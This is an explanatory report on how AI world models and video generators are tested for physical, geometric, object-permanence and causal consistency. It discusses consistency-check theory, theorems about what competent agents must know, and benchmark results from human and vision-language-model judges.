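# Checking AI world models through physical and causal consistency tests

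## World models and the constraints they can be tested against

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, often given an action by a person or machine. Some world models produce video of a street or a kitchen. Others predict what a robot's camera will show after its arm moves. Developers use them to make films and games, test driving software and train robots. Each prediction amounts to a claim about how the world behaves, but often there is no correct answer to compare it with, because no recording exists of what would have happened if a car had turned left.

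A tester can check a world model against constraints, which are relations that must hold in any real event of a given kind, under stated assumptions. For example, a dropped ball does not bounce higher than the point it fell from. A consistency test checks whether the model's outputs satisfy a constraint, so the tester doesn't need to know the one correct answer. If the outputs violate the constraint, the prediction or one of the tester's assumptions is wrong.

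### What counts as a world model

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to theories of mental models in cognitive science and to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict the next input from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber made the neural version influential in 2018. In their system, one network compressed each image into a code, a second predicted how the code would change, and a small controller learned to act in the environment simulated by those predictions (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *From Generation to Simulation*).

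Zidan and colleagues write the general form as a probability distribution:

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at time t, aₜ is the action taken, oₜ₊₁ is the observation that follows, such as a camera image, and rₜ is a reward. The model usually has no direct access to the state and must infer it from past observations and actions. Because the output is a distribution, the same start can lead to different continuations. Each continuation the model produces is called a rollout.

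Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, often reserve the term "world model" for a model of transitions combined with a predictor of reward. Others use it for almost any general-purpose simulator that a network has learned. Video generators that accept only a text prompt are a disputed case. Wang and colleagues leave them out of their survey because nobody can act in them, whereas Runway's *Introducing General World Models* (2023) counted the company's own generator, Gen-2, among the "very early and limited forms" of general world models. The dispute matters little for physical testing, because a clip can show a ball falling incorrectly whether or not anyone can act in the scene.

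### How each kind makes a prediction

Most video generators use diffusion, which means they learn to remove noise. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) explains the procedure for Sora. OpenAI used a network to compress the training videos, then cut the result into patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. It added noise to the patches and trained the model to recover the originals. To make a clip, the model starts from a grid of pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. It works on the whole clip at every step, so the end of an event can influence its beginning.

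An interactive world cannot be generated as a whole clip, because the user has not yet decided what to do next. Developers therefore convert whole-clip models into ones that generate frame by frame. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes this conversion in unusual detail. In Runway's model, each new frame depends on the opening description and first image, the current camera movement and text actions, and a sliding window of recent frames. This matters for object permanence, the fact that an object continues to exist in a definite place while it is out of sight. If a cup entered the scene after the first frame and left the picture before the window began, the model may have no information in its input for restoring the cup.

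A second weakness of frame-by-frame generation is that inaccuracies accumulate because each frame builds on the flaws of earlier ones, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) acknowledge in *Genie 3*. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) gives a formula for the worst case. If every step multiplies an existing error by a factor L greater than 1, an initial error ε grows to roughly Lᵀε after T steps. With L at 1.05, the error grows about 130-fold in 100 steps.

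Action-conditioned world models take a sequence of actions, such as key presses, camera movements or motor commands, and predict what follows. Google DeepMind (2024) showed with Genie 2 that different actions from the same starting frame lead to different continuations, which is necessary for asking "what if" questions. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a variant for robotic manipulation built on the company's Gen-4.5 video model. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3*, from June 2026, accepts action trajectories alongside text, images and video, and can also output action commands. It combines a diffusion generator with an autoregressive component for reasoning, which processes a sequence piece by piece.

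A smaller group of models predicts embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a video's content, instead of generating images of the future. The best known is Meta's V-JEPA family, which follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. One network turns the video into an embedding, and a second predicts the embedding of a part it has not seen. Training compares this prediction with the embedding of the actual part. The model can therefore ignore unpredictable detail, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree, but testers have only numbers to inspect. Among 163 papers that built a world model, Wang and colleagues found five models of this type, compared with 63 that used diffusion, though their selection rules excluded work with no action input.

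In a language-model agent, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text repeatedly chooses actions, such as running code, and reads the results. Such an agent is an unusual case because it does not have to output the next state of the world separately. Its picture of the world is implicit in what it writes and does. Zidan and colleagues argue that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world and generally keep no persistent record of its state. They base this on the kind of data the models work on and report no test of it. The claims an agent makes can still be checked. If it reports that ten grams of reagents in a sealed flask yielded twelve grams of product, a reader can reject the report without knowing what was in the flask, because mass is conserved.

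### Why developers speak of world simulators

The phrase spread with Sora. In February 2024 OpenAI presented larger video models as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". As evidence, it cited behaviors that it attributed to scale, because the model had no built-in notion of objects or space. People and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space when the camera moved. Objects were often, though not always, still there after being hidden or leaving the frame, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that Sora got the shattering of glass wrong, that food did not always change when someone ate it, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. It illustrated both the successes and the failures with selected clips and did not measure how often either occurred.

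OpenAI's *Sora* page also gave a practical goal, which was to build models that help people with problems requiring "real-world interaction". Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence because agents could train in an unlimited supply of generated environments. Training by trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous in a real kitchen or on a real road. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, uses its own world model to generate camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) for events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way. If the simulated car brakes better than a real one would, the driving software learns the wrong behavior, so a simulator needs to be more accurate for training than for filmmaking.

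By late 2026, companies commonly claimed that their AI models simulate reality. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced the video model Gemini Omni by saying "AI is moving from predicting text to simulating reality", according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, which builds on Omni, in October, according to GadgetBond's *Google DeepMind unveils Genie 4 AI world model* (2026). The leading systems are Omni, Genie 4, GWM Worlds 2 and Cosmos 3. Sora is no longer among them. OpenAI ended the product on April 26, 2026, according to a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025), although The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests it may return.

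Developers still acknowledge limitations alongside their claims. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page advertises "a new generation of world simulation" but lists as a limitation that object permanence can "shift or drift over time", more noticeably in longer sessions (a session lasts about a minute).

### Looking real and obeying physics

Visual realism and physical correctness are separate properties of a video. A generated clip can have flawless light, skin and water while the ball in it gains energy at every bounce, and a crude computer animation of grey discs can follow Newton's laws almost exactly without looking real. People can judge much of a video's visual realism, or its resemblance to real footage, from a single frame, but physical correctness concerns relations between quantities, many of which don't appear in any single frame.

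Training on prediction rewards resemblance more directly than physical correctness. Diffusion training typically scores a guess by its squared error averaged over the whole clip, with no term for energy or momentum. Suppose a ball 20 pixels wide crosses a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, filled mostly with grass and sky. The ball covers about 314 of the 921,600 pixels, or 0.03 percent. Drawing it in the wrong place causes errors both there and where it should have been, but these still affect less than 0.1 percent of the frame. Real systems work on compressed patches, so the figures only illustrate the proportion.

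This training may still be able to teach physics. A model that had learned how things fall would place the ball more accurately and score slightly better, and OpenAI's confidence in scaling depends on such small gains adding up. But a model can also get the same gain from a rule of thumb that works for the balls in its training videos and fails for others.

Following a text prompt can conflict with obeying physics. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Sora 2*, earlier video models would "morph objects and deform reality" to deliver what the text asked for. If a basketball player missed a shot, for example, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway. OpenAI says that in Sora 2 the missed shot rebounds off the backboard. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* likewise claims that its model does more than produce scenes that "look real", citing a better intuitive grasp of gravity, kinetic energy and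 fluids. Both announcements are developers' descriptions of their own products, illustrated with examples.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the models' design. A physics engine, the program that moves objects in a conventional simulator, stores the ball's position and velocity and calculates the next values from equations. A current world model instead samples a continuation that is likely given its training data. They call such a model a sampler of conditional distributions rather than a solver of physical evolution. This explains why nothing guarantees that its output will obey physical laws, but only testing can show how often a given model breaks them.

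### Four families of constraint

Under conservation laws, certain quantities, such as energy, momentum and mass, stay constant in a closed system. A ball dropped from height h onto a hard floor rebounds to e²h, where e is the ratio of its speed just after impact to its speed just before. The impact can only reduce the ball's kinetic energy, so e is at most 1, and a ball that rises to 1.2 metres after falling from 1 metre violates conservation of energy. This assumes that the ball was not thrown downward and the floor was not moving upward. With a fixed camera viewing the motion side-on, the ratio of the two heights is the same in pixels as in metres, so the test does not require knowing the real heights. The ratio is an example of a relational invariant, which is an equality, ratio or ordering between two measured quantities that holds whatever the camera, scale or frame rate.

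Geometry constrains how a three-dimensional scene appears in a flat image. For example, straight, parallel railway rails appear to converge on a single vanishing point. A simple camera with focal length f projects a point at (X, Y, Z) to (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the image. As a rail running in direction (a, b, c) recedes, its image approaches (fa/c, fb/c). This limit does not depend on where the rail starts, so every line parallel to it approaches the same point. Almost any two lines in an image cross somewhere if extended, so the test needs at least a third line, such as the platform edge. If the platform edge does not point to where the rails meet, the picture cannot show a station where all three lines are straight and parallel, provided that the lens does not bend them.

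Object permanence is the constraint that objects continue to exist when hidden. If a cup slides behind a box and someone lifts the box away, the cup should still be there, with the same color and size. A world model violates the constraint if the cup is gone or there are two cups. The tester has to know that nobody reached in from behind to add or remove a cup.

Causal structure covers both the order of events and their dependence on one another. A clip in which a glass cracks before the hammer reaches it has the order wrong. Dependence is harder to see, because one clip cannot show whether the glass would have shattered at the same moment without the hammer. If it would have, the model has learned only that such clips end in broken glass. To check, the tester needs an intervention, which changes one cause and holds everything else fixed. In this case, that means running a second rollout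 without the hammer.

The four families overlap, and other authors group the constraints differently. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* puts geometry and object permanence under spatial consistency, and physical law and causality under temporal consistency. Testing against any of these constraints assumes that the user wanted the ordinary world. In Runway's GWM Worlds 2, the prompt includes a written section of "laws" where the user can change gravity, so a ball that floats because the prompt removed gravity is not an error.

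A tester can look up a ball's height in a physics engine, but only six of the 163 systems that Wang and colleagues audited let a user query objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Testers therefore work from pixels, a model's internal activity or the claims in its text output. Some use a vision-language model, which takes images or video with text and answers in text, to judge a clip. Others measure prediction error, the difference between a model's prediction and what it then observes, or train a probe, a small classifier that looks for information in the model's internal activity. Comparisons with a simulator or a real robot provide a reference answer, so they are a useful check on tests that lack one.

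| Kind of test | What the tester observes | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rating | A verdict on a clip from a person or a vision-language model | The judge's own sense of how such events go, or a written list of rules |
| Measured law | Positions and speeds tracked through a generated video | An equation or ratio, such as the limit on bounce height |
| Geometric test | Lines, shadows and matching points in the images | The relations that one camera viewing one solid scene must produce |
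| Surprise test | Prediction error during an impossible event | Prediction error during a matching possible event |
| Probe | Internal activity while an object is hidden | The object's true position |
| Simulated world | Predictions by a model trained on a simulator's output | The simulator's own continuation, including in unfamiliar conditions |
| Changed cause | Two rollouts that differ in a single cause | The difference that this cause should make |
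| Robot comparison | The predicted result of a series of robot actions | A real robot carrying out the same actions |
| Fabrication check | Reported data, calculations and events | Arithmetic, physical limits and records of what took place |

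## What a violated constraint proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, generalized the reasoning behind consistency tests. They wanted to evaluate models that outperform people, since no person can grade such a model's answers. They tested models on chess, forecasting and legal decisions, but the same reasoning applies to a generated video of a bouncing ball.

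### Finding an error without an answer key

Suppose a model f receives inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and nobody knows the true answers. The tester needs a relation P that a person can check among the inputs, and a relation Q that must hold among the true answers whenever P holds. The model is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If condition P holds and the outputs violate constraint Q, at least one output is wrong, because the true answers would satisfy Q. The test does not show which one. For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of surviving the group, at least one of those probabilities is wrong, whatever Argentina's real chances are. When the output is a single video, n is 1. P might then be the condition that a ball drops onto a hard, motionless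 floor, and Q the constraint that it never rises above its starting height.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). If White and Black swap their entire setups, the player to move faces the same problem, so the true rating v is the same. If the engine rates one version 0.4 and the other −0.2, even a beginner who can't tell who is winning can conclude that at least one rating is off by 0.3 or more, because the two errors must add up to at least 0.6 whatever v is.

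The other checks used the same idea. Rotating a board does not change the expected result of the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Playing the only legal move, or the best one, should not change it either.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
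| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black, then cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68 percent to zero after the move was played. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

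The language models of 2023 did much worse at forecasting. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and for its opposite should add up to 1, but in 10.9 percent of pairs the sum was off by more than 0.2. On a test of Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, 58.8 percent of its answers were off by more than 0.2 on the researchers' scale. In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 of 1,560 defendants but granted it when the researchers made their criminal records worse. These models are long out of date, but the method does not depend on the model.

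### From one violation to an unreliable model

People often move quickly from "the ball gained energy" to "this model doesn't understand physics". Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. Real events of this kind satisfy the constraint.
2. The assumptions behind the constraint hold in this case.
3. The tester measured the relevant quantities correctly.
4. So this output is wrong.
5. So the model's other outputs are suspect.

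In chess, the steps up to the fourth are nearly certain. The rules are exact, the researchers could build positions without pawns, and the engine's rating is a number. Each step is harder to establish in a video.

A tester's constraint may be only a rule of thumb, unlike a well-established law such as conservation of energy. For example, a ball thrown forward usually keeps moving forward after it bounces, but one with enough backspin comes back toward the thrower. Constraints in language tests may not always hold either. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrased questions by hand but acknowledged that some pairs might describe different events, in which case different answers would not be an error.

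True laws also cause false alarms when a tester applies them to the wrong system. A system's momentum stays constant only if no outside force acts on it. A half-kilogram ball falling from rest gains about 4.9 kg·m/s of downward momentum in its first second because the Earth pulls on it. The ball and the Earth together conserve momentum, but the Earth's motion is far too small to see. A tester who required the ball's momentum to stay constant would reject every real video of a throw. Ignoring air resistance, the tester should require the horizontal momentum to stay constant and the vertical momentum to change at a steady rate. The limit on bounce height can also cause false alarms. A tennis ball dropped on top of a basketball can rebound well above its starting height because the basketball passes energy to it, so real footage appears to break the limit if the basketball is out of shot.

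Film editing violates a different assumption, that consecutive frames are a fixed time apart. Suppose a ball appears four metres further right from one frame to the next. At 24 frames per second, it would have had to travel at 96 metres per second, unless the film cut to a later moment between the two frames. A video generator trained on edited films may produce cuts too, so the tester has to rule out a cut before treating a jump like this as a physical error. An unchanged background doesn't rule one out. In the 1890s the filmmaker Georges Méliès made a woman vanish from her chair by stopping the camera while she walked away, and the rest of the scene stayed the same.

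A user can also set a law aside in the prompt, as with the option to change gravity in GWM Worlds 2, but that doesn't suspend every constraint. If a user asks for a wizard who lifts a piano with a wave of his hand, the floating piano isn't an error. But if the piano drifts behind a pillar and comes out as a harp, the model has probably made a mistake, since the user didn't ask for that. The tester has to decide which laws the prompt set aside, and can't do so from physics alone.

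Measurement error can look like a violated constraint. Suppose a tracking program finds that a ball fell 200 pixels and rebounded 204. If the program can misplace the ball by five pixels, the apparent gain in energy may come entirely from tracking error. Tests of language models also have to rule out errors of this kind. Fluri and colleagues asked the same questions four times to see how much of the inconsistency was random, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the large violations in their paraphrasing test. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which covers ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, describes an audit for badly formatted answers that could be mistaken for inconsistency. Such answers were rare and did not explain the patterns in the results.

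If the law, the assumptions, the measurement and the output were all correct, the constraint would hold. A failed check therefore proves that at least one of the four is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the model is at fault. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued more generally in 1906 that physicists can never test one hypothesis in isolation. A tester can still narrow down the cause by running the same check on real footage of similar scenes. If a thousand real bounces pass and the generated one fails by a wide margin, the model is the most likely cause.

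### What one error implies about other outputs

Even when the fault lies in the model, one wrong output may be only weak evidence that its other outputs are wrong. Fluri and colleagues argued that such simple failures made all of the forecasting models' predictions untrustworthy. The same reasoning would rule out the chess engine Leela, which gives contradictory ratings and still beats every human player. An inconsistency shows that a model is fallible, but the model may still be useful.

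How often the model fails matters more than whether it ever does. Because rollouts vary, a single impossible one shows only that the model gives impossible events some probability. Estimating that probability takes many rollouts, and the estimate applies only to the kind of scene the tester sampled. When Fluri and colleagues searched for inconsistent chess positions instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to nine times as many failures. Planning a robot's movements with a world model may unintentionally involve a similar search, because the planner favors actions the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

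A failed test is also better evidence about the next task when both depend on the same ability. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering. The rate of large violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent in the negation test but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent in the paraphrasing test, so fixing one kind of inconsistency did not make the forecaster more coherent overall. Similarly, a model that gets bounces wrong may still predict correctly where a parked car will be, unless the bounce errors come from a problem that affects both predictions, such as losing track of objects. A violation is therefore strong evidence about similar scenes, but weaker evidence about different ones. Its value as a warning also depends on how often the test wrongly flags clips that obey physical laws.

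### Why passing does not prove truth

Satisfying the constraint is necessary for an output to be true but not sufficient, because false outputs can satisfy it too. A chess engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four of the checks above, even though its ratings would contain no information about chess. Similarly, a forecaster that answered 50 percent to every question would satisfy the constraints based on negation, paraphrasing and Bayes' rule.

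For a physical example, imagine a generated clip of a water bottle falling from a bicycle on a particular street at noon yesterday. It bounces twice, lower the second time, and rolls under a parked van. The shadows all point the right way, and the bottle comes out on the far side of the van with the same dent. The clip breaks no law of nature, but there was no cyclist and no bottle. The laws cannot expose this, because they describe how a situation develops and leave open which situation occurred. Ignoring air resistance, the height of a falling object is

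h(t) = h₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and h₀ and v₀ are the starting height and upward velocity. Every choice of h₀ and v₀ gives a lawful fall. A tester who confirms that the bottle followed this curve has learned nothing about whether it ever fell. Only evidence from outside the clip, such as another camera or a witness, can settle that.

A prediction can also obey physics and still be wrong. A driving simulator might show a pedestrian waiting at the curb when a real one would have stepped out, though both are physically possible.

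Experiments on language models show that wrong answers can often pass a consistency check. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied questions from four financial datasets in ten ways and measured how consistently two families of frontier models answered. Of all the wrong answers, 60 percent had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, so a filter set at 0.8 would have let most of the errors through. The share of consistent answers that were wrong is a different figure, which also depends on how many right answers were consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites an earlier experiment that found little or no correlation between giving the same answer to paraphrased questions and answering correctly.

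Physical constraints can catch errors that self-agreement misses. If a model makes the same mistake in every rollout, the rollouts can agree perfectly, but a ball that gains energy in all of them still violates a law that does not depend on the model. Passing a test is stronger evidence when the constraint excludes more of the errors the model is likely to make. Adding checks for geometry and object permanence to a test of bounce heights excludes more false clips, although the clip of the bottle under the van would pass all three.

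### Theorems about what competent agents must know

Success across many tasks is a different kind of evidence. If an agent does well however its surroundings change, it seems it must have learned how they work. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this idea. It represents the environment as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well things turned out. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable.

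The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility, apart from the decision itself. A forecast of rain fits this condition, but steering a robot does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works, so no fixed policy is always best.
- The agent achieves low regret under every local intervention (one that sets or shifts a variable without reference to the others) and every random mixture of them. It receives the intervention as an input.
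- An observer who wants to reconstruct the network knows the utility function and the list of variables.

Under these assumptions, the observer can recover the whole causal network upstream of the utility from an optimal agent's decisions alone. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a cause never changes the expected utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximation that may miss weak causal links. When the regret is small, the approximation's error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

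The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a glass will break and earns one point for being right. The observer wants to know p, the probability that the glass breaks when an intervention keeps the hammer away. If p is 0.1, the agent bets that the glass survives. If someone breaks the glass directly, it bets on breakage. Now mix the two interventions, keeping the hammer away with probability q and breaking the glass directly with probability 1 − q. The glass breaks with probability qp + (1 − q), and the best bet switches when this equals one half, at

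q = 1 / (2(1 − p))

When p is 0.1, the bet changes at q ≈ 0.56. The observer tries many values of q, sees where the bet changes, and solves for p. The observer then repeats the procedure with the hammer forced to strike and gets a second probability. If it differs from 0.1, the hammer affects the glass. Richens and Everitt work backward from the utility in this way, one variable at a time, until they have the whole network.

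Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, changed the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the full state and acts without randomness. For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

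√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model.

This proof also relies on the agent switching between options. Suppose a robot's push moves a cup to the right place 70 percent of the time. The observer asks it to succeed either at most r times or more than r times in 100 pushes, and the robot's first action commits it to one option. A competent robot chooses "more than r" when r is 50 and "at most r" when r is 90. It switches near 70, so the observer can infer the probability from the switching point. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to know this probability, and Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

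They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

### Replies and extensions

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the 2024 theorem assumes agents are given a description of each intervention, whereas real agents have to notice changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that adapting without the description is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must also have learned the causal model. This answers the objection for agents that succeed, but leaves open whether any real agent comes close to succeeding under every intervention.

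The other objection is stronger. The theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behavior, but the post argues that this doesn't mean the agent itself uses the model. The observer chooses the variables, so two observers could extract different models from the same agent. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit on the 2025 result, which concerns what information the agent's policy contains, not how the agent uses it.

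Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the full state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes low average regret instead of success at every goal. It also proves that even a perfect record of what each action leads to does not, in general, determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

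The theorems offer less support for trusting a model that passes consistency tests than the papers' titles suggest. They concern agents that pursue goals, so they do not apply directly to a video generator. They assume the agent succeeds across a whole family of interventions or goals, but a tester can try only a sample. They also guarantee least about rare events. If a robot arm drops a glass once in a thousand attempts, the 2025 bound with n at 51 and δ at 0.1 allows an error of about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence even if its choices revealed almost nothing about how often the glass falls.

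## Ratings of physical plausibility by people and by models

The most common way to test the physics of generated video is to have people or a vision-language model score how well each video follows the laws of physics. Researchers generate the videos from prompts that describe events, such as a cup falling off a table. Nobody has to track the cup or calculate its speed, so a single test can cover splashing water, shadows, breaking glass and a child on a trampoline.

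The benchmarks VideoPhy (688 prompts) and PhyGenBench (160 prompts) established this design in 2024. Both scored videos coarsely. As Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhyGround*, VideoPhy's raters could say only whether a video followed physics, so a slightly crooked path counted the same as an object flying upward. PhyGenBench assumed that each video tested only one law.

### Requests for impossible events

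Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,050 prompts for *PhyWorldBench* and used them to test 12 models. The prompts cover ten categories, from simple motion to the movement of people and animals. Three paid raters watched each of the 12,600 videos and answered yes or no to whether the right objects were there, whether the event happened, and whether the physical effects on a prepared list appeared. A video succeeded only if a majority of raters answered yes to each question.

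The best model, Pika 2.0, succeeded on 26.2 percent of the prompts, and the weakest, LTX-Video, on 6.2 percent. These scores also depend on how well the models followed the prompts. Pika showed the right objects and event in only 52.1 percent of its videos, so roughly two-thirds of its failures would have counted as failures even if the physics had looked right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

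One category, "anti-physics", contains prompts for physically impossible events, so a video can't match both the prompt and physics. When the prompt described a glass of wine with gravity reversed, one model produced a still image of an ordinary glass of wine. No model succeeded on more than about 4 percent of these prompts, and Pika succeeded on 1.1 percent.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models prioritize imitating their training data over understanding physics. The anti-physics scores alone can't support this, because a conventional simulator with fixed gravity would fail the same prompts even though it calculates every fall from an equation. The conclusion also depends on failures on ordinary prompts, and there were many. All 12 models failed when the prompt described a stone and a feather dropped in air, with the stone falling much faster.

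### Scores for separate laws

In a May 2026 benchmark, Lin and colleagues divided physical plausibility into 13 laws. Six concern solid objects: gravity, inertia, momentum, collisions, the behavior of materials, and the rule that solids don't pass through one another. Five concern liquids: buoyancy, displacement, flow, splashing at boundaries, and continuity (liquid doesn't appear or vanish). The other two concern reflections and shadows. Eight models each generated 250 videos from text prompts and starting images. Raters scored each video from 1 to 5 on the two to four laws that applied to it. They also scored its match to the prompt, the order of events, and the persistence of objects.

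| Model | Overall | Solid objects | Liquids | Reflections and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-27B-A14B | 3.28 | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.55 |
| Veo 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| OmniWeaving | 3.10 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.22 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-14B | 2.91 | 2.81 | 2.98 | 3.38 |
| LTX-2.3-22B | 2.69 | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.98 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 2.63 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.77 | 3.35 |
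| LTX-2-19B | 2.56 | 2.46 | 3.04 | 2.78 |

The two leaders, Veo 3.1 and Wan, tie overall, but Veo 3.1 is almost half a point better on liquids and Wan is slightly better on solid objects. The last column is the least certain because it is based on 47 pairs of a prompt and a law, compared with 693 for solid objects.

PhyGround's prompts state the outcome. A prompt in an older benchmark might describe only a ball rolling across a table, while PhyGround's would add that the ball reaches the edge, falls off and bounces. The model then has to attempt the event, and raters know what to look for. But stating the outcome removes part of the test, since a world model that guides a robot has to predict the fall without a prompt that describes it. Gu and colleagues found that describing the physical effects in the prompt raised the scores of all seven open models they compared. PhyGround's scores may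 therefore overstate how well the models would predict the same events without those descriptions.

### How accurate human raters are

Most benchmarks treat human ratings as the correct answer. Lin and colleagues recruited 459 raters through universities, hid the models' names from them and gave each about 13 videos. They then excluded 107 raters for signs of carelessness, such as giving every physical law the same score or never playing the video.

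Excluding ties, two of the remaining raters who had scored the same pair of videos agreed on which was better 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Average ratings were much more consistent. When the researchers randomly split the raters into halves, the two halves ranked the eight models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). Researchers can therefore rank models reliably by averaging ratings, even though one person's rating of one video is unreliable.

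Raters can also agree and be wrong. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 untrained viewers on a mix of real clips and generated clips that contained clear physical errors. The score was the percentage of real clips that viewers called realistic minus the percentage of faulty clips that they called realistic, so a perfect viewer would score 100 and a guesser 0. Viewers scored between 25 and 37 on clips filmed from an outside viewpoint, depending on which model had generated the faulty clips, and between 48 and 62 on first-person kitchen clips. People catch many gross errors, but an untrained viewer's failure to notice any is only weak evidence that a clip obeys physical laws.

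Trained raters watched videos from five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and could replay them in slow motion. They found at least one error in 83.3 percent of the third-person videos and 93.5 percent of the first-person ones.

A rater can also judge plausibility correctly and still miss the failure that matters to the user. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested robot videos generated from prompts that gave an object a property its appearance did not reveal. One prompt described the tea in an ordinary teapot as being as thick as molasses. In Wan 2.2's video, the tea poured like water, and the video received the top plausibility rating because ordinary tea pours that way. Of 47 such videos that raters considered plausible, 34 did not show the stated property.

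### How accurate model judges are

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many benchmarks also use vision-language models as judges, and some developers use scores from such judges as training rewards. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of judging is difficult for these models. Its method, PQSG, breaks a prompt into yes-or-no questions that depend on one another. If the prompt describes a mechanical grabber dropping a tennis ball onto a pillow, the judge first answers whether the ball and pillow are present, then whether the grabber releases the ball, and then whether the pillow gives way. If the grabber doesn't release the ball, the later questions automatically count as "no".

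The models wrote good questions but often misjudged what happened in the video when answering them. GPT-5.5's questions covered 99.6 percent of the points in questions written by people. On 30 videos, its answers matched human answers on 88.4 percent of questions about objects, but only 63.4 percent of those about actions and 64.6 percent of those about physics. PQSG's overall scores had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings of the videos when GPT-5 answered the questions, compared with 0.80 when people answered them.

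Zhang and colleagues gave their viewing test to ten model judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best scores were 19 on outside-view clips and 10 on first-person clips, well below the untrained viewers' scores. The judges usually erred by passing faulty clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed about three-quarters of the faulty outside-view clips and nine-tenths of the faulty first-person ones. In *RoboJudge* (2026), GPT-5.5 overlooked errors as obvious as duplicated stickers and extra hands.

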